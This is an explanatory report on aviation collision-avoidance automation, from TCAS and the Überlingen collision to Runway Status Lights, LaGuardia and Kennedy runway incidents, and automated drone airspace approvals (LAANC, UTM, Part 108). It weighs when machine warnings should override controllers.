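TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, much as ground radar does, and the replies include each aircraft's altitude. It uses the time a reply takes to arrive to calculate distance, and a directional antenna to estimate direction. According to the German investigators' report on Überlingen (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), TCAS tracks aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

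Every second, TCAS estimates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point of approach, essentially by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic alert when 48 seconds remain. A voice announces "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but should not manoeuvre yet. When 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the vertical speed indicator shows in green how fast to climb.

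The times are shorter at lower altitudes, where aircraft routinely fly closer together. FAA slides give a range of 20 to 48 seconds for traffic alerts. Time alone would be misleading for two aircraft converging very slowly, so TCAS also uses a minimum distance, between 0.3 and 1.3 miles for a traffic alert. It issues no resolution advisory if it calculates that the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally, or within about 1,000 feet of the ground, where the 2025 Washington collision happened.

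Resolution advisories concern only vertical speed. TCAS picks the direction that gives enough vertical distance, preferably without making the aircraft cross through each other's altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange their choices by radio, so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If both units choose the same direction at once, the one whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

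Suppose two airliners at 36,000 feet are converging at 720 knots, or one mile every five seconds. The pilots get traffic alerts when they are 9.6 miles apart and resolution advisories at 7 miles. The design assumes that pilots start to respond within five seconds and change their vertical speed with a gentle acceleration of a quarter of gravity. An aircraft then takes about three seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. That leaves about 27 seconds before the two aircraft would meet, by which time it has climbed or descended roughly 710 feet in total.

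| What the crews do | Vertical gap when the aircraft meet |
|---|---|
| Both follow their advisories | About 1,420 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | About 710 feet |
| One follows ten seconds late, the other stays level | About 460 feet |
| One follows, the other moves the same way at the same rate | None |

### Überlingen, second by second

A Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles. They were over Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss air traffic control centre in Zurich.

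Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 (all times are UTC). Controllers had done this on quiet nights for years, and management tolerated it. The remaining controller handled the two airliners at one workstation and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen at the next. He used a different radio frequency at each and rolled his chair between them.

Technicians were also changing the centre's sector layout that night. Their work removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screen and, from 21:23, left him with only a faulty backup telephone system. He tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, without success. Controllers at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre got a conflict alert at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They couldn't get through either, and the rules did not let them instruct another centre's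 aircraft without coordinating first.

The Zurich controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend and still keep the aircraft legally separated. He gave the instruction a minute after that. The BFU timeline lists the other events.

| Time | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews get a traffic alert. The aircraft are 9.9 miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
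| 21:34:56 | 36 | He finishes speaking and the Tupolev starts down. At the same moment, TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS "says" climb. The instructor in command replies: "He is guiding us down." |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich. Nobody hears it. |
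| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller gives the Tupolev the other aircraft's position, but puts it on the right instead of the left. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller, now dealing with the Airbus, does not hear it. |
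| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. His instruction came first, and he repeated it more urgently while they were still discussing the contrary advice from TCAS. Their flight manual described visual lookout and obedience to air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, with TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator.

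Simulations by EUROCONTROL, Europe's intergovernmental air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

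The investigators named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction to climb. The investigators also blamed the Swiss air traffic control provider's management for leaving one controller to work alone at night, and they found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Criminal trials and claims for damages followed.

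### The near miss over Japan

Much the same thing had happened in Japan seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and gave a Boeing 747 an instruction to descend that he meant for a DC-10. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain had already begun to descend and kept going, so both aircraft were descending. He saw the DC-10 and avoided it at the last moment with a violent manoeuvre that injured about 100 people on board.

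The Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the Überlingen accident. They asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to make clear that TCAS instructions take precedence over the controller's.

### Whose instruction counts

In 2002, ICAO's procedures described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. European training guidance did tell pilots to follow TCAS if it contradicted the controller, but the guidance was not legally binding on either aircraft at Überlingen. A technical annex also warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but few pilots would have looked there for operating rules.

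ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office BAZL, says pilots must obey immediately, even against a clearance.

Most of the rules for controllers already existed. After a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance. The controller may still tell the crew about other traffic.

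The controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft from any others directly affected by its manoeuvre as soon as it leaves its clearance in order to follow the advisory. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that the aircraft is back on its clearance. If the aircraft is still returning, the controller can instead issue a new clearance, and becomes responsible again when the crew acknowledges it.

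A controller can therefore lose responsibility without knowing it. The Boeing left its clearance about 34 seconds before the collision, but its crew did not report this until 21 seconds later, partly because other transmissions were blocking the frequency. In between, the controller repeated an instruction that contradicted TCAS, which broke no rule. Since the 2003 change, pilots must ignore such an instruction, which is more reliable than expecting the controller to know about the advisory in time.

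### Reversals and ACAS X

TCAS could already reverse an advisory in 2002, but it didn't at Überlingen. To prevent repeated changes of direction, the software required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two aircraft were less than 100 feet apart and descending at almost the same rate. The Tupolev had dropped slightly below the Boeing, so the Boeing's crew closed the gap when they obeyed the instruction to descend faster.

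Engineers had developed a fix before the accident. EUROCONTROL found in simulations that the fix would have reversed the Boeing's advisory and kept the aircraft apart if the crew had responded. It went into version 7.1 of TCAS, which can reverse an advisory in what Flight Safety Foundation material calls a "vertical chase". According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1*, the new version also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

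Europe did not require TCAS II version 7.1 on all existing airliners until December 2015, more than thirteen years after the Überlingen collision. Updates to a system with authority can therefore be as slow as updates to the purely advisory conflict alert.

The successor system, ACAS X, chooses advisories differently. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead describe how aircraft are likely to move and assign a cost to each outcome. A collision has an enormous cost, a reversal a much smaller one, and an unnecessary advisory a smaller one still. A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected cost in every possible situation:

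J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here s is the situation, including the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the time left until closest approach and any advisory already in force. The action a is an advisory, or no advisory, and c is its immediate penalty. P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ one second later. The calculation starts at the closest approach, where the result is known, and works backwards.

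Engineers do this before installation and store the results in a large table. In flight, ACAS X checks the table every second and allows for uncertainty in its measurements. It doesn't learn from experience, and pilots hear the same kinds of instruction as before. The method should reduce unnecessary advisories without reducing safety, but its behaviour depends on whether the assumed penalties and aircraft movements are realistic.

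### Why this machine got authority

TCAS is useful only in emergencies that leave no time for discussion. A crew that first checked the advisory with the controller could spend nearly a third of the available 35 seconds on the radio exchange alone.

The decision is also unusually simple. TCAS chooses among climbing, descending and limiting the vertical speed, while software that resolves conflicts minutes ahead has to account for routes, weather, arrival times and other traffic. A mistaken advisory also usually does little harm, perhaps moving the aircraft a few hundred feet up or down before it returns to its clearance.

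TCAS operates independently of ground equipment and controllers. At Überlingen the telephones failed, the visual alert was off and the only controller was busy elsewhere, but both TCAS units worked as designed. They also updated their tracks every second, while Zurich's radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds. TCAS is not completely independent, however, because it could still produce errors if an aircraft's transponder reported the wrong altitude.

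Accidents created political pressure to require TCAS. In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people, and the following year Congress ordered airlines to install the system. Europe required it on larger airliners from 2000. TCAS took over none of the controllers' work, because ICAO's rules require them to separate aircraft as if none had TCAS, and pilots still flew the avoidance manoeuvres themselves.

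These conditions make TCAS a poor precedent for automatic clearances ten minutes ahead, but it shows that neither aviation law nor professional pride rules out obeying a machine over a controller. After two cases in which a crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, ICAO decided that pilots should follow TCAS. The BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS does. The coordination between aircraft is an even stronger reason, because a pilot who overrides an advisory to avoid a collision also undermines the advisory that the other crew is following, and can cause the collision as a result.

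### How often pilots obey

Pilots often don't follow the advisories properly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They judged compliance in two ways for 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
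|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method checks only whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gets an instruction to level off. A pilot who waits five seconds and then responds exactly as the design assumes will still be climbing at about 550 feet a minute after eight seconds, and will fail. The second method accepts a change in the right direction at the expected rate.

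IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, and its pilot counterpart IFALPA repeated the strict figures in a joint statement, including the claim that 34 percent of crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. That figure is probably far too high, and Michalski and Drozdowski themselves think the strict method may overcount opposite responses. After twelve seconds the two methods give nearly the same result, 55 and 54 percent followed, so "about half" is a fair summary.

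The results were worse for instructions to climb or descend, with only about a third of crews complying at best, whichever method the researchers used. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business-jet pilots. A weak response can still help, and the sample contained too few close encounters to show how much danger the poor responses caused.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. About 65 percent of the advisories were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude next to another aircraft's. The pilot usually intends to level off there anyway, and many in the industry believe pilots wait until they reach that altitude. This may explain some of the delay, but it can't explain the poor response to instructions to climb or descend.

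The same researchers checked two weeks of airline flights and found TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed on 1.4 percent of them. Another 0.6 percent had it in a mode that gives only traffic alerts. Most of the weakness therefore comes from crews who don't properly follow the advisories they receive. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), EUROCONTROL ranks such non-compliance among Europe's top five operational safety hazards. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add compliance measures based on the second method to its data service in 2025 so airlines could monitor their own crews.

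Pilots thus follow TCAS less consistently than the rules require. Airbus has addressed this by letting the autopilot fly the advisory, first on the A380 in 2009. According to 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, the company was partly concerned that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, but if they do nothing, the aircraft now follows the advisory. This is about level 7 on the ten-level scale.

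### Should controllers see the advisories?

A transponder can also send details of an advisory to ground radar, which is how EUROCONTROL's researchers got their data. Only some air navigation service providers show these messages to controllers.

The case for showing advisories to controllers is that they would no longer depend on a busy crew to report an advisory, and would be less likely to contradict it. But the message arrives only when the radar next interrogates the aircraft. It also shows what TCAS instructed, which may differ from what the crew is doing, given how often crews don't comply. Controllers' representatives have wanted the law settled first, because a controller who sees an advisory before the pilot reports it might otherwise have to decide whether to stay silent while still responsible for separation.

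At Überlingen, the benefit of showing the advisory to the controller would have depended on a few seconds. Zurich's radar picture refreshed at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24, so the previous update would have been at about 21:35:00. An advisory displayed then would have given the controller three seconds before he repeated his instruction to descend. If the advisory had missed that update, it would have appeared nine seconds after he repeated the instruction. He could still have withdrawn the instruction then, if he was looking at the screen.

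## Runway lights that warn pilots directly

TCAS instructs pilots without going through a controller, but it gives no instructions close to the ground, so it can't prevent collisions on runways. Twenty American airports have a system called Runway Status Lights to prevent those collisions. Without any action by a controller, it turns on red lights in the pavement when a runway is unsafe to enter or take off from.

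### How the lights work

The lights depend on ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X), which combines surface radar with transponder signals to track aircraft and vehicles on and near the runways. ASDE-X shows the traffic on a display in the tower and warns controllers of likely collisions. A separate processor uses the same tracks to switch the lights on and off.

Runway entrance lights run along a taxiway from the hold line, where aircraft wait, to the runway. Takeoff hold lights are on the runway itself and turn red when an aircraft is in position to depart while another aircraft or a vehicle is in the way, and neither kind of light turns green.

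Suppose a jet is about to land, and a controller who has forgotten about it clears an airliner to cross the runway. FAA's *Runway Status Lights Pilot Reference Guide* gives the speeds and times in this sequence:

1. As the jet nears the runway, the entrance lights turn red at every equipped taxiway along it. Airports can adjust the distance at which this happens.
2. The airliner's pilot has a clearance but sees red lights, so the pilot stays behind the hold line and tells the controller. The controller has no other way of knowing that the lights are on.
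3. The jet lands. The lights at each taxiway go out two to three seconds before the jet reaches it.
4. When the jet has slowed to about 80 knots, the lights stay on only at taxiways it could reach within 30 seconds. At about 34 knots, they all go out.
5. The airliner crosses once the lights are out and the controller has confirmed the clearance.

The lights go out slightly early so traffic can keep moving. This is safe if the waiting aircraft has stopped. On one LaGuardia taxiway, the hold line is about 160 feet from the runway, and an aircraft would have to average 36 miles an hour to reach the runway in three seconds. A vehicle that is already moving fast has a much smaller margin.

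### Red forbids, but dark permits nothing

A pilot needs a clearance to proceed, and the lights must be off. If the lights are red, the pilot must stop and contact the controller, even after receiving a clearance. If stopping would be unsafe, for example because the aircraft is already on the runway, the crew uses its own judgement.

Runway status lights can confirm a clearance but cannot replace one, so drivers still need a clearance after the lights go out. According to FAA's *Runway Status Lights Vehicle Operator Reference Guide*, drivers may see the lights turn on and off several times while waiting for a clearance.

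For pilots, these instructions are in FAA guidance, which is not itself a regulation. They fit existing law fairly well because pilots can already refuse an unsafe clearance.

The FAA's web page *Runway Status Lights* describes the system as "fully automatic, advisory". But pilots aren't allowed to choose between a red light and a controller's clearance, so in practice the lights have authority. Even so, the FAA reported in a safety alert that crews had ignored red lights in several cases after receiving a clearance.

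Some airports also have stop bars, rows of red lights across a taxiway at the hold line. The FAA's *AIM* (2023), the manual for pilots, warns them never to cross a red stop bar, even with a clearance. The lights turn off after the controller clears the aircraft, so they reinforce the controller's decision, whereas Runway Status Lights can contradict it.

### Why "stop" is easier to trust than "go"

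The lights can only forbid movement, so a crew needs both the controller's clearance and no red lights before proceeding. A false red light makes an aircraft wait. If the lights wrongly stay off, the crew is no worse off than at an airport without them, as long as nobody takes unlit lights to mean that it is safe to proceed.

Suppose controllers wrongly clear one crossing in a million into the path of another aircraft, and the lights miss one in ten of those cases. Dangerous crossings would then fall to one in ten million, so a failure rate of one in ten is tolerable for the lights. The same rate would be disastrous for a machine that gave permission on its own, which would have to be wrong less than once in a million crossings just to do better than the controllers.

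A stop signal also requires less information than permission to cross. For a stop signal, the processor only has to determine that something fast is using the runway or is about to use it. To give permission, it would also have to determine that nothing else was in the way and that the aircraft had somewhere to go on the other side.

Crews who saw many false red lights would probably start to doubt the real ones. The bigger limitation is that this argument works only on the ground. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and be safe, but an aircraft in flight must keep moving, so an automatic system that separated flights would have to issue the riskier kind of instruction.

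### From a recommendation to 20 airports

In 1991 the NTSB asked the FAA to speed up work on a system that would warn controllers of runway conflicts. In July 2000 it asked for direct warnings to flight crews at every airport with scheduled passenger service. It suggested using lights, stop bars or a data link.

The FAA developed a prototype of the lights at Dallas/Fort Worth. In a 2008 audit, the DOT OIG called the lights "a viable technology" that did not add to controllers' workload. AVweb's *Runway Lights Should Be Deployed* reports that pilots, pilot union officials, and air traffic managers and staff supported the test systems and knew of no harm to capacity. The remaining work included connecting the prototype to different radar systems at other airports.

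After installing the lights more widely, the FAA reported a 52 percent lower rate of runway incursions at 15 airports, according to AVweb's *FAA Completes Runway Status Lights Rollout*. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway but shouldn't be. The fall may partly reflect other changes, such as better signs and training. The FAA also counted 15,484 "potential saves", which can't mean prevented collisions, because runway collisions were never nearly that common.

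In 2016 the FAA planned to have the lights at 23 airports by the end of the year, but it stopped at 20. The main obstacle to adding them at more airports is the surveillance they need. The FAA budgeted $549.8 million for 35 ASDE-X systems, or nearly $16 million each. Route Fifty's *Project runway* (2008) reports that by early 2008 the agency had spent 57 percent of the money and had 11 systems running. By 2021, 35 airports had ASDE-X and eight had a similar system. The FAA has since stopped extending either system to more civil airports because both cost too much to install and maintain.

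In 2023 the FAA turned to cheaper technology:

- traffic displays for towers without surface surveillance
- an alert for aircraft lined up with the wrong runway
- a device that reminds controllers when a runway is occupied or closed

All three help only controllers. The NTSB objected that it had asked for warnings to crews, and in 2024 it classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that auditors were still asking the FAA for cost estimates for the new tower technology.

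The FAA settled for advisory tools mainly because of cost, which fits the view that automation remains advisory because adoption has lagged. The broad support for the lights is weaker evidence that people would support giving automation more authority, because the lights took no work away from controllers.

### When the tower alert worked, and when it didn't

Ryan (2026) reports in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* that the most serious American runway incursions rose 44 percent that year, although the total fell slightly. Serious cases are so rare that their number can vary a lot from year to year, so investigators' accounts of individual cases are more useful for comparing the two kinds of warning.

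The tower alert did better at New York's Kennedy airport on 13 January 2023. An American Airlines crew, distracted by takeoff paperwork, missed a turn and taxied across a runway where a Delta jet had begun its takeoff. The entrance lights turned red only as the American jet's nose crossed the hold line, ten seconds after the Delta jet started rolling, and the American captain responded by crossing faster. The lights had worked as designed, because they do not respond to a departing aircraft until it reaches about 30 knots with strong acceleration, or about 50 knots without it.

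The tower alert came about two seconds after the lights. The controller cancelled the takeoff five seconds later, and the Delta crew closed the throttles four seconds after that. The jet stopped 500 feet from the crossing. The NTSB concluded that the alert had probably prevented a collision and asked the FAA to review when the lights come on.

The tower alert failed at the same airport on 17 April 2024. One controller had cleared a Swiss jet for takeoff while another cleared four airliners to cross its runway. According to the NTSB, ASDE-X gave no alarm because the jet had not passed the thresholds for a departure, which include a speed of about 47 knots. The jet's crew saw the traffic and stopped. Lower thresholds would give earlier warnings but would probably cause more false alarms from aircraft that are only taxiing.

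Neither system helped in time in Boston on 20 June 2026, according to CNN's *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*. An American Airlines jet began its takeoff, stopped because of a false cockpit warning, and later started again towards a crossing runway where a Delta flight was about to land. The controller had lost track of the American flight. The stoplights had gone out after an earlier landing and did not turn red again until the Delta flight was on final approach. By the time the tower alarm sounded, Delta's pilots had broken off their landing. The alarm also confused the controller, who thought it was about a small aircraft already getting out of the way. The two jets came within 670 feet of each other.

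### The LaGuardia collision

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck crossing the runway to reach an emergency. Both pilots died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events, with times here rounded to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 33 | The entrance lights turn red. The truck is standing about 460 feet from the runway. |
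| 20 | The controller clears the truck and the vehicles with it to cross. The jet is 4,400 feet from the crossing. |
| 17 | The truck's crew repeats the clearance and starts moving. |
| 12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately tells the truck to stop. The truck keeps accelerating. |
| 7 | The jet touches down. The truck has passed the hold line at about 24 miles an hour. |
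| 4 | The controller tells the truck to stop again. It is just over 100 feet from the runway. |
| 3 | The lights go out, as designed. |
| 2 | The truck enters the runway at 30 miles an hour. |

ASDE-X gave the tower no warning. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and they were so close together that the display showed only two radar targets. The software could not track the truck reliably, so it did not predict a conflict. The lights worked because their logic needed only the jet's track. The FAA had recommended in May 2025 that airports fit such vehicles with transmitters, but doing so was voluntary, according to FODNews.

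The lights were red when the controller gave the clearance and when the truck crossed the hold line, so the rules required the crew to stop. The preliminary report does not explain why they didn't. The truck's turret operator heard "stop stop stop" on the radio but did not at first know who it was for.

As at Überlingen, a crew followed the controller against a correct automatic warning, but this time the rule already clearly gave the warning priority. The crew went ahead anyway, and neither a clearer rule nor better detection of the jet would have stopped them. A barrier might have, but it would also have blocked emergency vehicles whenever the system was wrong.

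### Warnings in the cockpit

In its report on the 2023 Kennedy incident, the NTSB asked the FAA to work with manufacturers on cockpit alerts for traffic on runways, on taxiways and on approach, and to require them on new airliner designs and existing airliners. The alerts would work at airports without ASDE-X, such as Austin, where in February 2023 a landing FedEx jet came within about 170 feet of a departing Southwest jet in fog.

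Direct alerts would also save time. At Kennedy, nine seconds passed between the tower alert and the Delta crew's response, and the controller took five of those seconds to understand the problem and speak. The Delta jet doubled its speed, from 47 to 94 knots, in roughly those nine seconds.

Equipment known as ADS-B In receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and cockpit alerts could use them. An alert that relied only on those broadcasts would not have detected the truck at LaGuardia. AeroSillage's *Incursions de piste* (2026) reports that Boeing is developing an alert for conflicts with both aircraft and vehicles. By November 2026, negotiators in Congress had agreed on ADS-B In for a safety bill, but the bill's military provisions still needed approval.

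That month the FAA also recommended that airline, charter and fractional-ownership crews say aloud which runway they are about to cross, as AIN's *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators* (2026) reports. Operators with an automatic voice advisory or equivalent technology are exempt. The callout could catch a wrong turn like the one at Kennedy, but it would not reveal that another aircraft was using the runway.

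## Automatic airspace approval for drones

Unlike Runway Status Lights, which can only signal pilots to stop, the automated Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) can authorise flights. It clears small drones to fly in controlled airspace near American airports, usually within seconds and without a controller's approval.

Drone pilots need permission from air traffic control to fly in the controlled airspace around airports, and FAA staff at first processed every request by hand. DRONELIFE reports that the volume of applications strained both the agency and drone operators. The FAA introduced LAANC as a prototype in 2017 and made it permanent in 2018, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Issues Millionth Airspace Authorization to Drone Pilots Under LAANC Program*.

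### From request to approval

Suppose a surveyor wants to photograph a building site near Daytona Beach's airport from 150 feet. The process is set out in FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* and, for the map, in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues, 2025):

1. The surveyor enters the place, time and altitude in an app from one of the private companies the FAA has approved.
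2. The software finds the site on a grid map. Each cell is about half a nautical mile across and has an altitude ceiling, which the local air traffic facility set beforehand. Ceilings generally go up in steps of 50 or 100 feet and are lower near the airfield.
3. It compares the requested altitude with the ceiling. If the ceiling is 200 feet, the request passes.
4. It checks for temporary flight restrictions, military and other special airspace, and current notices to pilots.
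5. It approves the flight and sends a copy of the approval to the facility's manager. The surveyor normally doesn't have to call the tower.

LAANC is at about level 7 on the ten-level scale because it acts, then informs a person. The manager can cancel an approval later, but FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs* requires the operator to acknowledge the cancellation before it takes effect. The facility can telephone the operator if they don't respond or time is short.

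If the surveyor asks for 300 feet, the request goes to the manager, who can only approve or deny it. If the manager does nothing, the request expires three hours before the planned flight. So flights below the ceiling go ahead unless somebody objects, but higher ones need somebody's consent. Recreational flyers can't use LAANC to request an altitude above the ceiling.

Few approvals need a manager's review. At the three airports Wallace and colleagues studied, LAANC issued 4,422 of 4,464 approvals automatically over thirteen months, though this count excludes refusals. Nationally, about 92 percent of the 540,674 authorisations in 2023 were automatic.

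### Judgement moved to the map

Air traffic facilities still decide how high drones may fly, but they mostly do so by setting one ceiling for each cell. A manager looking at a single request might allow 300 feet on a quiet morning, but the cell's ceiling has to be safe on busy mornings too, because LAANC doesn't check where the aeroplanes are.

This makes the computer's task very easy. A conflict probe has to predict where two aircraft will be in ten minutes, while LAANC only compares the requested altitude with a number on a map and looks up some restrictions. People made the difficult judgement when they chose that number, and they had time to think about it.

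A badly chosen ceiling affects every flight in the cell. The Daytona Beach map has 405 cells, and LAANC issued 3,344 approvals there in the thirteen months. The controller on duty may also not know about a particular drone, because the manager decides whether to pass the information on.

### Volumes and violations

LAANC had handled just over 22,000 requests by August 2018, according to DOT OIG. In fiscal year 2025 alone, it received 561,351 from commercial and other non-recreational operators and about 200,000 from recreational flyers, based on figures in the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*. The FAA expects the annual total to pass one million in fiscal year 2028.

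Little published evidence exists on how often LAANC approves a flight it shouldn't. DOT OIG announced an audit of the approvals in 2018, but its 2020 report on the FAA's drone systems, *FAA Lacks Sufficient Security Controls and Contingency Planning for Its DroneZone System*, focused on security and contingency planning. Researchers have looked more closely at whether drone pilots ask for approval at all.

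In *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, researchers monitored one area of controlled airspace for 30 days. They detected 271 drone flights and found 94 LAANC approvals, but could match only 7 percent of the flights to an approval. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed some matches, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many pilots never requested approval.

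Wallace and colleagues studied drone flights using the identification signals that most drones must broadcast. Of the 6,037 flights with altitude data, 1,354 (22 percent) went above 400 feet, according to figures in DroneXL's *Embry-Riddle Study Drones Breaching FAA 400 Foot Limit* (2025). The study did not separate authorised flights from violations, as Wilder (2025) notes in *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds*, so the 22 percent is not a violation rate.

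LAANC can't stop a pilot who doesn't use it. The ceilings protect aeroplanes only as far as drone pilots respect them, and automating the approvals did not solve that problem.

### Traffic management without controllers

LAANC doesn't check for other drones, so two operators can get approval for the same place and time. Uncrewed traffic management, or UTM, is meant to keep their drones apart. It is designed mainly for airspace below 400 feet, where the FAA provides no air traffic services, according to DOT OIG's *FAA Has Made Progress UAS Traffic Management Framework Key Challenges Remain*. Under UTM, the FAA sets the rules, and operators coordinate their flights through private software services.

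Each service shares its customers' planned flights as blocks of airspace with start and end times. Suppose one company has reserved a corridor from 14:00 to 14:06, and a second company plans a delivery that would cross it at 14:04. The second company's software detects the overlap before takeoff and delays the launch by a few minutes or plans a route around the corridor. During flight, the software checks that each drone stays inside its own block.

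AERA, the FAA's 1981 plan for automatic clearances, would also have compared planned paths and changed one if they conflicted. But an airliner is usually already flying when a conflict is found, while a delivery drone can wait on the ground at almost no risk. UTM can therefore hold a drone back when a flight might be unsafe, which gives it much of the safety of a red runway light.

The software also needs a rule for which flight gives way. Under the European Union's U-space regulation, which has applied since January 2023, each drone flight in airspace that a country designates as U-space needs authorisation from a certified service provider. Special operations, such as police and medical flights, have priority, and among other flights the earliest request takes priority. This rule is easy to automate and to check afterwards, but it favours operators who can plan early over those who respond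 to orders as they arrive.

Controllers don't approve individual drone flights in U-space, but where it lies inside controlled airspace, they keep the power to temporarily close part of it to drones to make room for crewed aircraft.

The main American trial is in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, where delivery companies share airspace and exchange flight plans under a common technical standard. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the FAA concluded from the trial that industry can effectively govern many aspects of such a system. That is encouraging, but the companies had all committed to the same standard, and it is less clear how UTM would cope with dense traffic or an uncooperative operator. Drone traffic elsewhere is still light. Wallace and colleagues' sensors never recorded more than nine flights at once in Indianapolis.

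### Flights beyond the operator's sight

UTM matters most for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, which still need individual permission from the FAA. By December 2025, the agency had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, to replace this case-by-case approach. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it had been under White House review since July and was still there on 3 December. The final text was not public when Harrison (2026) wrote *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, so the details below come from the proposal and may change.

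A companion rule, Part 146, would require FAA certification for companies whose software removes conflicts between planned flights or monitors whether drones keep to their plans, as Crowell & Moring explain in *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Drone operators could provide these services for themselves after going through the same approval process, according to NBAA (2025), the business aviation association.

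Unmanned Systems Technology's *AirData Tops 65M Flights Prepares Fleets for Pending FAA Rules* (2026) reports that the pending rules would move responsibility for flight safety from the individual remote pilot to the operating organisation. The organisation would have to show that its staff are qualified, its aircraft are airworthy and its procedures are followed. Its drones would also have to detect and avoid other aircraft. The organisation would therefore be mainly responsible for keeping its drones clear of other traffic, and no controller would separate each flight.

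Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would give some of that duty to the pilots of crewed aircraft, depending on whether their aircraft broadcast their positions electronically.

| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way |
|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | The drone |
| Doesn't broadcast, and is using an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, or over the most densely populated areas | The drone |
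| Doesn't broadcast, elsewhere | The crewed aircraft, in certain circumstances |

A computer can apply this rule easily, but a pilot may not be able to. In flight tests that Wallace and colleagues cite, pilots spotted only 13.6 percent of stationary drones. A glider pilot without a transmitter could therefore have to give way to a drone that most pilots would not see.

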